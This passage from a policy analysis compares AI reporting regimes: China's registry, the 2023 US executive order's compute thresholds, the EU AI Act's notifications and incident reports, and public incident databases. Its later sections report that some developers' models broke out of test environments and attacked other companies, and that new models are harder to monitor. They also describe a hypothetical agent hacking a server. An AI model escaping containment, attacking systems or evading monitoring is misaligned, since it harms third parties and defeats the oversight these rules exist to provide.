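Convergence Analysis expected the draft to cover frontier models, even though it did not mention them, because its thresholds depended on the damage and not the technology. If an AI system shut down a power grid, the operator would have had to report it within an hour, which is enough time to raise an alarm but not to establish that a model was at fault. The thresholds would have missed a chatbot that told one patient to take a dangerous dose, or a model that tried and failed to break into another company's computers. China's content rules are little help with near misses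 like the failed break-in, unless the model also produced illegal content.

### Registration and testing in one procedure

China opened its algorithm registry before it tested generative models, and the two are connected. Sheehan and Du argued in 2022 that officials "didn't know what they didn't know", and that they could learn from even a thin record what to ask for next. They compared the registry with China's early internet controls, which outsiders called futile but officials gradually tightened as they learned. The generative AI filing followed within about a year, which fits that prediction. It uses the same criterion of public influence, and companies usually complete the algorithm filing first.

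But the tests do not depend on the older registry's records. Officials get the information they need from providers, which come forward because app stores check filings and the CAC can suspend their services. The American drug law of 1938 worked similarly. China's first registry helped the later testing, perhaps a great deal, but there is little evidence that it was necessary in practice.

The second procedure combines registration and testing in one step, and a model is listed publicly only at the end. The list is therefore more reliable than one based on companies' unchecked claims, since officials have at least had access to each model. It is also less complete, because it omits models still in testing and models for internal use, which never enter the procedure.

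The workload of testing may also limit how far a country can take this approach. One lawyer told Bit Wise that the CAC was struggling with the number of filings and was considering full tests for high-risk models only. In August 2024 the head of the CAC promised to simplify the process and reduce its cost to companies. To choose which models to test, officials would need basic information about all of them, which a simple registry could provide.

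### Political control or general safety

Convergence Analysis sees the registry primarily as a way to align algorithms with the political and social aims of the Chinese Communist Party. There is strong evidence for this. Whether a company must file depends on its system's influence over public opinion, the 2022 rules require companies to promote "mainstream value orientations", and subversion is the first risk on the test list. Zou and Zhang, two academics in Sydney and Beijing, also find that the 2023 measures focus particularly on information content. Sheehan and Du add that the public has no part in judging these systems, since the government decides what counts as a risk.

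The rules also have purposes besides political control. The 2022 provisions limit price discrimination and protect children, older users and delivery workers. Providers must test for sex discrimination and leaks of personal information, which also concern regulators elsewhere. The 2025 standard requires regular checks for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. The 2024 standard told providers to pay attention to long-term risks, including AI that can deceive people or copy itself, and to the use of AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons.

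That clause had no test or pass mark, and the list of 31 risks does not include any of these dangers. A developer could meet every numerical requirement without finding out whether its model could help someone make a weapon. The political reading therefore fits what China measures better, while the general one describes what the same procedure could do. Officials already have access to public models before launch and could add tests for dangerous capabilities without designing a new system. The 2025 standard did not add such tests, and it has no equivalent of the clause on long-term risks.

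## The 2023 US executive order's reports on models and computing clusters

In 2024 the United States required companies to report on their largest models, including ones they had not yet trained, though it has never had a federal registry like China's. Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days to start requiring reports from developers of very large models and owners of very large computing clusters (Federal Register, 2023).

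### A defence law used to collect information

Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that helps presidents ensure American industry can supply the national defence. It lets officials demand reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony. BIS, which ran the scheme, said in the Federal Register (2024) that makers of aircraft, surveillance equipment and security software were already using AI, so the government needed to know who was developing the most capable models, and whether those models were reliable and well protected. The government also wanted warning of anything dangerous an enemy could do with them.

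Most of this is close to BIS's ordinary work, since its surveys under the Act usually cover matters such as employment, supply chains and finances. The warning about dangerous capabilities is further from that work, because officials learn little about the supply of military equipment from a test of whether a model can copy itself. Such tests were still the most important part of the reports for safety.

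Section 4.2 used the Act only to collect information. It set no minimum test results, and a company that reported an alarming result could still release the model immediately.

Developers had to describe their current and planned training, who owned and held the model weights, and how they protected the training and the weights. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model as an adversary would, and what they had done in response. Owners of computing clusters had to report each cluster's existence, location and total computing power. McKernon and colleagues later left locations out of their proposal.

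### What each threshold catches

The duty covered "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as models with at least tens of billions of parameters, trained on broad data, that are good at tasks posing a serious risk to security, or could easily be made so. One such task was helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. A model met the definition even if its developer released it to users with safeguards.

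Because nobody can test a model's abilities before it exists, the reporting duty depended on the amount of computation used in training. Until the Commerce Secretary set other conditions, it applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences, such as DNA. A computing cluster had to be reported if its machines were in one data centre, were connected at more than 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second.

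A chip for training large models performs about 10^15 operations per second, so the cluster threshold corresponds to 10^20 / 10^15 = 100,000 chips. In practice chips spend much of their time waiting for data. At 40 per cent utilisation, 100,000 of them need about 29 days to reach the model threshold. A company that trains for a month on a cluster of this size would therefore meet both thresholds, but many other projects would meet only one:

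| Project | Training time at 40% utilisation | Model report | Cluster report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northgate's 40,000 chips, general model of 1.1 × 10^26 operations | 80 days | Yes | No |
| Two data centres with 60,000 chips each, general model of 2 × 10^26 | 48 days | Yes | No |
| One data centre with 200,000 chips, general model of 5 × 10^25 | 7 days | No | Yes |
| One data centre with 150,000 chips that only run a finished chatbot | – | No | Yes |
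| 100 chips, biological model of 1.1 × 10^23 | 32 days | Yes | No |

The cluster reports could show officials in advance who was able to train a frontier model, but not what the owners would do with their chips. The model threshold covered developers who trained slowly on fewer chips or divided the work between sites. It was also the only threshold that covered biological models, which need about a thousandth of the hardware. If a laboratory with 100 chips did not report its model, the cluster reports would not have revealed it.

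Both thresholds also depend on how companies count operations. BIS's 2024 draft counts multiplying two numbers and adding a third as two operations. When measuring a cluster's speed, it excludes gains from "sparsity", a shortcut that lets a chip skip some calculations and lets its maker advertise a higher speed. The draft does not specify a number format. Many chips are about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, so a cluster could reach the threshold with 100,000 chips or with 50,000, depending on which speed its owner uses.

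### Test results before there was a standard test

The order required the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to produce guidance on red-teaming within 270 days, or by late July 2024. But Commerce had to start requiring reports, with test results, by late January. Until the guidance was ready, companies had to submit the results of any red-team tests they had run on biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, influencing real or virtual events, and self-replication.

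A company that had never tested for self-replication therefore had no result to submit, which created the same incentive to test less that weakens McKernon and colleagues' registry. Two companies that had both tested whether their models could help with biological weapons might have used different questions and testers, so officials could not have told whether the company with the better result had a safer model or an easier test.

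BIS published its draft rule nearly seven weeks after NIST's deadline, but in its list of questions it still requested results from "relevant" red-team testing without naming a standard. Officials could have learned from the reports which tests companies used, which is a good reason to collect them early, but the reports were a poor basis for deciding which models were safe.

### The survey and the quarterly rule

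BIS collected the first reports through a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline. It sent the survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning dual-use foundation models. Officials had drawn up this list without a registry, which supports the view that frontier developers were easy to find in 2024, but officials could not know whether the list was complete.

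The Act generally forbids officials from publishing the answers, so the public knows little about what BIS learned. In September BIS estimated that "between zero and 15 companies" exceeded the thresholds. That is a strangely wide range for an agency that had surveyed the industry eight months earlier, although BIS may have been protecting its respondents. BIS also said that all or virtually all models in use fell below the model threshold, so the most useful answers were probably about future models, security and clusters.

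The draft rule of September 2024 would have made the reports regular:

1. By 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October, a company notifies BIS of any training run or new cluster above the thresholds that it plans for the next six months.
2. BIS sends questions on training, security, ownership of the weights and test results, and the company has 30 days to answer.
3. If an answer is incomplete, the company has 14 days to correct it. It has seven days to respond to requests for clarification.
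4. A company with nothing more to report confirms this every quarter for seven quarters, and can then stop.

BIS expected the work to take 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 330 hours per company if there were 15. It also proposed a different definition of a cluster, which required connections faster than 300 gigabits per second but did not require all the machines to be in one data centre. Two sites with a fast enough link might then count as one cluster. Biological models would have had a separate survey.

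A 29-day training run could start and finish between quarterly notifications. If a company decided on 16 April to start such a run on 1 May, its next notification would be due on 15 July, about six weeks after training had finished. Few companies could find 100,000 chips at two weeks' notice, but one that already owned them could train and release a model before it had to notify BIS. BIS would usually have had earlier warning because the duty covered planned runs, but a requirement to notify it before each run would have closed the gap.

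### Foreign customers of American cloud companies

The quarterly rule would have applied to American citizens, permanent residents and organisations, and to anyone in the United States, so a foreign developer could have rented American chips from abroad without filing anything. Biden addressed this through a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and made the cloud companies responsible for reporting.

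The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a rule proposed that January, combined this instruction with one President Trump gave on 19 January 2021. Trump wanted cloud companies to identify foreign customers because hackers were renting American servers for attacks and moving on before investigators could trace them. Under the proposal, a provider would collect each customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and internet addresses. It would verify the identity of foreign customers and of any foreigner who controlled a customer or owned at least a quarter of it. It would also have to make its foreign resellers do the same.

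The provider would file a second kind of report when it knew that a foreign customer's transaction could result in a large model being trained with abilities useful for cyber-attacks. The report would contain the customer's details and information about the training run, including estimated compute, start and completion dates, and training and cybersecurity practices. It would not contain safety test results, so the government would have learned less about the dangers of a foreign model than about those of an American one.

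Cloud companies do not always know what their customers are doing, so the definition of knowledge was important. It included awareness of a high probability, and officials could infer that awareness if a company deliberately avoided the facts. A provider that rented 100,000 chips to a foreign AI laboratory for a month would have struggled to claim it did not know. BIS also gave the example of an American company that agrees to train a modest model for a foreign client, then realises during training that the model will qualify. The company must report the transaction from then on.

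Providers could avoid the identity checks if the Commerce Secretary approved their programme for preventing abuse, but they would still have to report training runs. Violations could lead to civil or criminal penalties. BIS's estimate that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 companies is of little use, because the upper figure includes every American telecommunications reseller, although BIS thought most of them did not resell cloud computing.

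One gap in the plan was the order's interim definition, which covered a foreign model only if it needed more than 10^26 operations and its developer trained it on a cluster that met the 10^20 threshold. A foreign version of Northgate, with 40,000 chips, would not have been covered. BIS could have fixed this, because it intended to set its own technical conditions later. Another gap was BIS's decision not to count foreign subsidiaries of American cloud companies as American providers.

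Some respondents to an earlier consultation doubted that identity checks would work at all, because skilled attackers would evade them. Others warned that the power to restrict customers from particular countries would send business to foreign competitors. In *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, supported the aim but expected the measures to be ineffective. The objection about evasion seems weaker for the training reports than for the hacking rules. A hacker can rent a server under a false name for a few dollars, but a customer who wants tens of thousands of chips for weeks has to negotiate a contract and pay a very large bill.

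### Compute as a measure of risk

Critics also objected to the thresholds themselves. One was Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, from the Center for Data Innovation, another think tank. The main argument against the thresholds is that compute measures the effort that went into a model, while the danger depends on what the model can do and who uses it.

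In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and programming in DeepSeek's own tests. R1 was built on an earlier model, V3, for which DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens of training data. The usual rule of thumb puts V3's training at 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) = 3.3 × 10^24 operations, about a thirtieth of the American threshold. In September 2025 DeepSeek reported that turning V3 into R1 cost $294,000, about a twentieth of the cost it had reported for V3. R1 also performs better because it works through a problem at length before it answers, and a threshold for training compute does not count the operations performed at that stage.

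DeepSeek is a Chinese company with its own chips, so neither American proposal would have applied to it. But an American developer could use the same methods and stay well below the threshold. The EU's lower threshold of 10^25 would not have covered V3 either. Hadfield concluded in 2026 that a threshold based on danger has to keep falling. But if it falls far enough to include efficient new models, it will also include older, weaker ones that used more compute.

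The best defense of a compute threshold is that a developer can work out the compute from its plans before buying any chips, whereas a tester needs at least a partly trained model. This is convincing for a reporting rule because mistakes do fairly little harm. If the threshold catches a harmless model, its developer spends a few hundred hours on paperwork.

A badly set threshold does more harm when it triggers a restriction than when it triggers a report. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule restricted exports of the weights of models above a compute threshold, as Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains. Under that rule, a badly set threshold could block the sale of a harmless model or allow the export of a dangerous one.

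Missed models are the more serious problem for reporting too. A compute threshold is good at finding the first developer to reach a new level of ability, because that usually takes a great deal of compute, but it often misses developers who reach the same level later with less. If the ability is helping to make a biological weapon, the later models are just as dangerous, and there may be more of them. The order let the Commerce Secretary revise the thresholds, but BIS kept 10^26 in its 2024 draft. The threshold was a reasonable way to choose which companies to question first, but it would have needed a second test, based on measured abilities, to remain useful for long.

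### Revocation and the voluntary order of 2026

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, as a note in the U.S. Code records. BIS's quarterly reporting rule was meant to carry out that order, and BIS had not finalised it by mid-November 2024, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*. The revocation also removed the basis for the cloud proposal's reports on training runs, but not for its identity checks, which Trump's own 2021 order had called for. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* still listed the whole proposal as not enacted in March 2025.

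Trump returned to the subject on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, which allows developers to submit certain frontier models to federal agencies for review 30 days before public release (Mondaq, *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). An earlier draft reportedly set the period at up to 90 days, but Trump withdrew it over concerns about competition with China (Arnold & Porter, *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight*, 2026). Agencies had until 1 August to design the framework (Latham & Watkins, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, 2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that some of the order's tasks resemble those in Biden's order, but that it does not impose licensing or compulsory clearance.

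In *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models*, the law firm Crowell & Moring describes the new order as broader than Biden's, even though it is voluntary. It does go further in one respect, because officials can examine the model itself and not just the developer's description. They don't need a registry for this, since the developer brings the model to them. But they see it only if the developer agrees, and only when a release is near. Biden's order required companies to report a large model while they were still planning it, even if they never meant to release it.

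## The EU AI Act's database, notifications and serious-incident reports

The European Union began requiring reports from AI developers on 2 August 2025, just over six months after the United States dropped its own requirement. Developers of the largest general-purpose models must now notify the European Commission of them, evaluate them and report serious incidents. These duties start at a tenth of the American compute threshold. The EU AI Act also provides for a public database, but it covers "high-risk AI systems", which are products built with trained models for sensitive uses such as hiring or border control, rather than the models themselves.

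| Instrument | What it covers | Who receives the information | Applies in practice from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database (Articles 49 and 71) | High-risk systems | The Commission and, for most entries, the public | 2 December 2027 |
| Notification (Article 52) | General-purpose models above 10^25 operations | The Commission | 2 August 2025 |
| Incident reports (Article 73) | High-risk systems | National authorities or the Commission's AI Office | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
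| Incident reports (Article 55) | General-purpose models with systemic risk | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 August 2025 |

None of these duties applied at the end of 2024. The Act became law on 1 August 2024, but its provisions take effect in stages, as the recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explain. Commentary from early 2024 often uses the drafts' numbering, in which the database was Article 60 and incident reporting was Article 62.

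### The database of high-risk systems

The Act classifies a system as high-risk because of its use, regardless of its size. Annex III lists the uses, which include hiring, credit scoring, marking exams, policing and migration. A small program that ranks job applicants therefore belongs in the database, while a frontier model belongs there only if someone sells it for one of the listed uses.

According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a provider, the company that puts the system on the market, first proves its identity and registers itself, then fills in a form for each system before selling it or putting it into service. Public authorities must also register their use of a high-risk system, but private companies need not, so the database would show that a city council uses a certain hiring tool but not that a supermarket does. Safety components of critical infrastructure,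 such as the water or electricity supply, go into national databases instead.

The European Commission's text of *Article 71* requires most entries to be public and machine-readable. Entries on policing and migration go into a restricted section. Only the authorities can see entries for systems in real-world tests, unless the provider agrees to publish them.

The European Commission's *Annex VIII* lists the database's fields. Providers give the system's name, purpose and status, the countries where it is on sale, and a short description of its data and logic. They also upload its instructions and a declaration that it conforms with the Act. Public authorities add summaries of their assessments of the system's effects on fundamental rights and data protection.

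A provider must assess a system before signing the declaration of conformity, so assessment comes before registration, as it does in China's filing for generative AI. Registration is required for sale but doesn't make the assessment possible. The entry can later help officials see which hiring tools are on the market and decide which to inspect.

The registration form has no field for the general-purpose model a system uses. If a model turned out to have a dangerous fault, officials could not search the database for the hiring tools and credit scorers that depend on it. McKernon and colleagues wanted to link incident reports to a registry to allow this sort of tracing, and the EU could get much of the benefit by adding this one field to the form.

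### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier and postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety law, such as medical devices (Council of the European Union, 2026, signed text).

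The Omnibus postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the classification rules and most of the duties. It did not postpone the articles on the database and incident reports, which are elsewhere in the Act. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 71*, for instance, still gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date for the database. The duties to register systems and report incidents therefore already apply on paper, but they do not yet cover any system, because no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply. The dates in the table above follow this interpretation, which the Omnibus does not state explicitly.

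Even in 2028 the database will have large gaps. A system already on the market when the rules start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly, and the exemption covers every later copy. A company that sells one copy of a hiring tool in November 2027 can keep selling it unchanged for years without an entry in the database. Only systems meant for public authorities have a fixed deadline to comply, 2 August 2030.

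The Omnibus also shortened the registration form for systems exempt from the high-risk rules. A system with a listed use is exempt if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider decides whether its system qualifies, but still has to register. The Commission's 2025 proposal would have abolished this registration, but legislators kept it and removed two fields, one for the countries where the system is on sale and one for a summary of the provider's reasons. The public will be able to see which exemption a company has claimed, but not its reasons for claiming it. National authorities can still ask for the full assessment.

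According to the recitals, the delay happened because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities. Providers did not know exactly what to assess their systems against, and some countries had nobody to check the results. An earlier database would have solved neither problem, which is a reason to doubt the claim that registries must come first.

### Notification at 10^25 operations

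The Act has a class of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the European Commission explains as the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models of the time, or from others with an equivalent impact. Under Article 51, a model belongs in this class if it has "high impact capabilities" or the Commission decides that it is equivalent to a model that does. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations (EY, 2025).

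The European Commission's text of *Article 52* gives developers two weeks to notify the Commission after a model meets the threshold "or it becomes known that it will be met". Developers allocate their computing power in advance, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, so they usually know before training ends whether a model will meet the threshold. Early warning matters most for models with public weights, because nobody can withdraw the weights once they are released.

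A developer can contest the classification by sending arguments with its notification. It has to show that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, it rejects them and the model keeps its classification. Submitting arguments does not suspend the developer's duties.

The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, even if the model falls below 10^25 operations. Its criteria include the model's size, test results and number of users. A developer with new reasons can ask for a reassessment six months later, and every six months after that. This power only partly answers the objection that compute thresholds miss efficient models, because the Commission has to hear of such a model from someone other than its developer.

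Models that other companies modify are another difficulty. Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. The Stanford researchers who retrained LLaMA for less than $600 would have been far below that threshold.

The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. Article 52 sets no date for the first list and specifies no contents besides the models. A bare list of names would comply, and the public would learn about as much from it as from the registry McKernon and colleagues proposed, where outsiders could only check whether a model had an entry.

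### From notification to evaluation

Notification and evaluation are connected, but less directly than the order of the articles suggests:

1. The developer estimates the training compute. Above 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities and classifies it as one with systemic risk.
2. The developer notifies the Commission, which now knows that the model exists or soon will.
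3. Because of the classification, Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from attack.
4. The Commission can request documents under Article 91 to check that the developer has done this.
5. If the documents are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model itself under Article 92, or appoint independent experts to do so.

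The legal duty to evaluate comes from the classification in step 1, so a developer that fails to notify the Commission must still test its model. But notification matters in practice, because the Commission can hardly check the tests of a model it doesn't know exists.

Steps 4 and 5 come closer to supporting the claim that information must come first. Before the Commission can test a model for compliance, it has to show that its requests for information were not enough. This is a legal order of priority, but the information comes from a letter to one company, not from a registry. The Commission can also bypass this order and evaluate a model directly to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel.

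Article 55 is short, so independent experts drafted a Code of Practice to show developers how to comply with it. The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must comply with Article 55 in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed, according to the news site Arab48 (2026), while Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not.

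Signatories have to examine four risks in every model of this class: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber-attacks and harmful manipulation. They send the AI Office a "model report" with their evaluation results, sample questions and answers, any reports by outside testers, and their reasons for thinking the model is safe enough to release. They update the report at least every six months for their most capable models. This is much more than McKernon and colleagues asked for. Having to cover all four risks also removes part of the signatories' incentive to test less.

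### What counts as a serious incident, and who must hear of it

The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

- the death of a person or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

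The word "indirectly" makes the definition fairly broad. If a system misreads a scan, a doctor therefore withholds treatment and the patient dies, the death counts. But the harm has to happen, so providers have no duty to report near misses. The Commission's original proposal of 2021 also covered incidents that "might have led" to harm, but legislators removed those words.

The European Commission's text of *Article 73* sets the deadlines for high-risk systems, and the Code sets those for general-purpose models:

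| Result of the incident | High-risk system, Article 73 | General-purpose model, Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement of people's rights in several countries | 2 days | No separate deadline |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
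| Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days | 15 days |

These are the latest permitted dates. Under Article 73 a provider must report as soon as it has established a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between its system and the harm. It can send an incomplete report first and the rest later. The Code requires an update at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved, and a final report within 60 days after it is resolved.

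The Code's five-day deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches goes beyond the Act, whose definition of a serious incident does not mention cyber-attacks or stolen weights. A developer that has not signed the Code could argue that the theft of its weights is not a serious incident until someone uses them to do harm. When such a developer does have to report, Article 55 requires it only to do so "without undue delay" and sets no number of days.

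Under the Code, reporting deadlines run from the moment the developer learns that its model was involved in an incident. This is fair, because a developer cannot report an incident it does not know about, but it also means that a developer that monitors its models poorly will have fewer deadlines to meet.

For high-risk systems, the report normally goes to the market surveillance authority (the national product-safety regulator) in the country where the incident occurred. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures and must immediately inform the Commission. Meanwhile, the provider investigates and must not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause before telling the authorities.

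Under an exception created by the Omnibus, the report usually goes to the AI Office if the same company or group develops both the system and the general-purpose model behind it. The AI Office then forwards the report to the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. If an American company has its representative in Ireland and its hiring tool harms applicants in Portugal, the Irish authority will get the report, but the new provision does not mention the Portuguese authority.

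The Commission was supposed to issue guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025. It published a draft on 26 September, with a template for reports, according to Latham & Watkins, and took comments until 7 November. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists aims that include an early warning system to let authorities spot harmful patterns. According to the law firm Freshfields, a provider would judge environmental harm by how long the damage lasts, how far it extends and whether it is reversible, and would use the business address of the system's user if nobody knows where an incident took place. The draft covers high-risk systems only, so developers of general-purpose models have to rely on the Code.

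### A model from training plan to incident

Northgate, the invented company whose Heron 2 needed 1.1 × 10^26 operations, has signed the Code and now plans a smaller model for the European market. The new model will have 10^11 active parameters and 2.5 × 10^13 tokens of training data, so training it will take 6 × 10^11 × (2.5 × 10^13) = 1.5 × 10^25 operations. Neither the model nor Northgate's cluster would have reached the thresholds in Biden's order, but the model is above the European threshold.

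**Notification.** Northgate's directors approve the plan on 1 March 2027, so the company knows that it will pass 10^25 operations and must notify the Commission by 15 March. Training starts on 8 March. At 40 per cent of full speed, the cluster performs 1.6 × 10^19 operations per second, passes the threshold after about a week and finishes after eleven days. Without the words "becomes known that it will be met", the two weeks would start only once training passed the threshold, and Northgate could wait until 29 March to notify the Commission, ten days after training ended.

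**Evaluation.** Northgate decides not to contest the classification. Under the Code, it has four weeks from its notification to adopt a safety framework, a document setting out which risks it will test for and which results would stop a release. Northgate said in its imaginary registry entry for Heron 2 that it had not tested for self-copying. Under the Code it must test for it, because self-copying is part of the risk of losing control. Normally it must also let qualified outsiders test the model, unless it can show that the model is as safe as one already assessed, or has searched for testers and found none.

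**Release.** Northgate releases the model on 1 June. The model report is due by then, although the Code lets a developer acting in good faith send a short interim report first and the full one up to 15 working days later. Neither report needs the Commission's approval, so the procedure is not a licence, and millions of people could be using the model before an official has read the test results. If the Commission later finds the risks too high, it can restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the market.

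On 10 September, a customer's software agent running on Northgate's model breaks into another company's server and copies its records. The victim traces the attack and informs Northgate on 20 September. Northgate must send the AI Office a first report by 25 September. It closes the case on 1 November, after changing the model's safeguards, and must send a final report by 31 December. If the intrusion had shut down part of the power grid, the first report would have been due on 22 September. If the victim's firewall had stopped the agent, Northgate would probably not have had to report anything, even though the model would have behaved the same way.

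The customer has no duty under Article 73 in September 2027, because the high-risk rules do not yet apply. If the customer launches a hiring tool built on the same model in 2028, and the tool unlawfully rejects women in Portugal, the customer reports to the Portuguese authority within 15 days. If Northgate had made the hiring tool itself, it would report to the AI Office instead.

### Enforcement since August 2026

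For the first year that these duties applied, the Commission could not punish developers that ignored them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

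The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, a Saturday. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August, which is more likely to be right because his firm represents developers in these procedures. One set of requests dealt with safety, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Some news reports merge the two sets and say that all of these companies were asked about safety. The AI Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could bring it information that developers leave out.

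Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told journalists in Lisbon that the companies had replied and that the AI Office was analysing the answers. She slightly overstated the law when she described testing by outside experts as an obligation under the Act. Article 55 requires evaluations, but the rule on outside testers is in the voluntary Code.

On 6 November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken out of test environments and attacked other companies. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, which had occurred in Europe and which models were involved. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reports that the Commission also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices, and about reports that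 new models are becoming harder to monitor.

Virkkunen confirmed that both companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires. But she said that the Commission still had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, and that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. This is evidence that a reporting duty alone may not give regulators a clear view of incidents. The EU had the duty, the deadlines and the threat of fines, but it still had to write to two of the world's best-known developers to ask how many incidents they had had, although it knew enough to ask because of the reports.

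Virkkunen said that requests for information always come first and that investigations could follow. Three civil society groups and other signatories, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders in an open letter to go further. According to Uuk's summary, their main complaint is that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and they ask the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' compute figures and evaluation results. Article 92 gives the Commission the legal power to verify evaluation results. Compute is harder to check because the notification contains the developer's own estimate and the Act gives the EU no separate record of who owns the chips.

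## Public incident databases and the attempt to standardise them

Like the Commission, volunteers, researchers and an intergovernmental body learn about AI incidents from the press. They began collecting incidents from news stories and court papers before any law made developers report them. The three main collections are the AI Incident Database (AIID), the AIAAIC Repository (AI, algorithmic and automation incidents and controversies) and a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. They are useful records of what can go wrong, but they rely on information that is already public.

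### How an event becomes an entry

The AIID opened to the public in November 2020, and anyone can submit a source to it. An event qualifies if a source alleges that an AI system helped to harm people, property or the environment, or nearly did. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, set out the procedure:

1. An editor saves the source, such as a news article or a court filing, as a "report".
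2. The editor looks for an existing record of the same event and, if there is one, attaches the report to it. A lawsuit over a crash does not become a second incident.
3. For a new event, the editor asks whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. If so, the event does not qualify.
4. The editor writes a title and a description of about 500 characters, then records the system, its developer, whoever used it and whoever suffered. Words such as "allegedly" mark claims that nobody has proved.

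An event counts as a near harm here only if something outside the system prevented the damage. It qualifies if a worker cuts the power to a robot that is moving dangerously, but usually not if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down. Northgate's software agent, stopped by another company's firewall, would probably qualify, although EU law would not require a report. But the editors would need a published source, and Northgate would have little reason to publish one.

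The AIAAIC Repository began in June 2019 and covers controversies as well as incidents. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) explains that its editors find or receive media reports, judge their relevance, impact, credibility and volume, then classify, summarise and approve them. The repository held more than 1,100 entries in July 2023. In September 2023, the AIID had 547 incidents, supported by 2,813 reports.

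By the end of July 2026, the AIID's incident numbers had reached 1618 (Atherton, *AI Incident Roundup*, 2026). The number of separate incidents is probably a little lower, because editors retire the numbers of duplicates.

The OECD's monitor is much larger because it is automated. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a daily process in which a news service covering over 150,000 articles groups those about the same event. About 1,000 of these groups a day concern AI. One language model discards groups that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, which caused harm, and hazards, which plausibly could. The larger model then classifies the individual articles, and each event gets the majority label. Another model summarises the event from three leading articles and checks whether the monitor already includes it.

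The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* held about 18,935 entries in mid-November 2026. Its software applies the term "hazard" broadly, and that month's entries included a German official's forecast of 800,000 lost jobs over 15 years, Norway's limits on new data centres, and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese components. The AIID's editors would normally exclude a forecast. The monitor also stops adding articles to an event after four days, and the OECD warns that later coverage will probably appear as a separate event.

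### Why the counts are not rates

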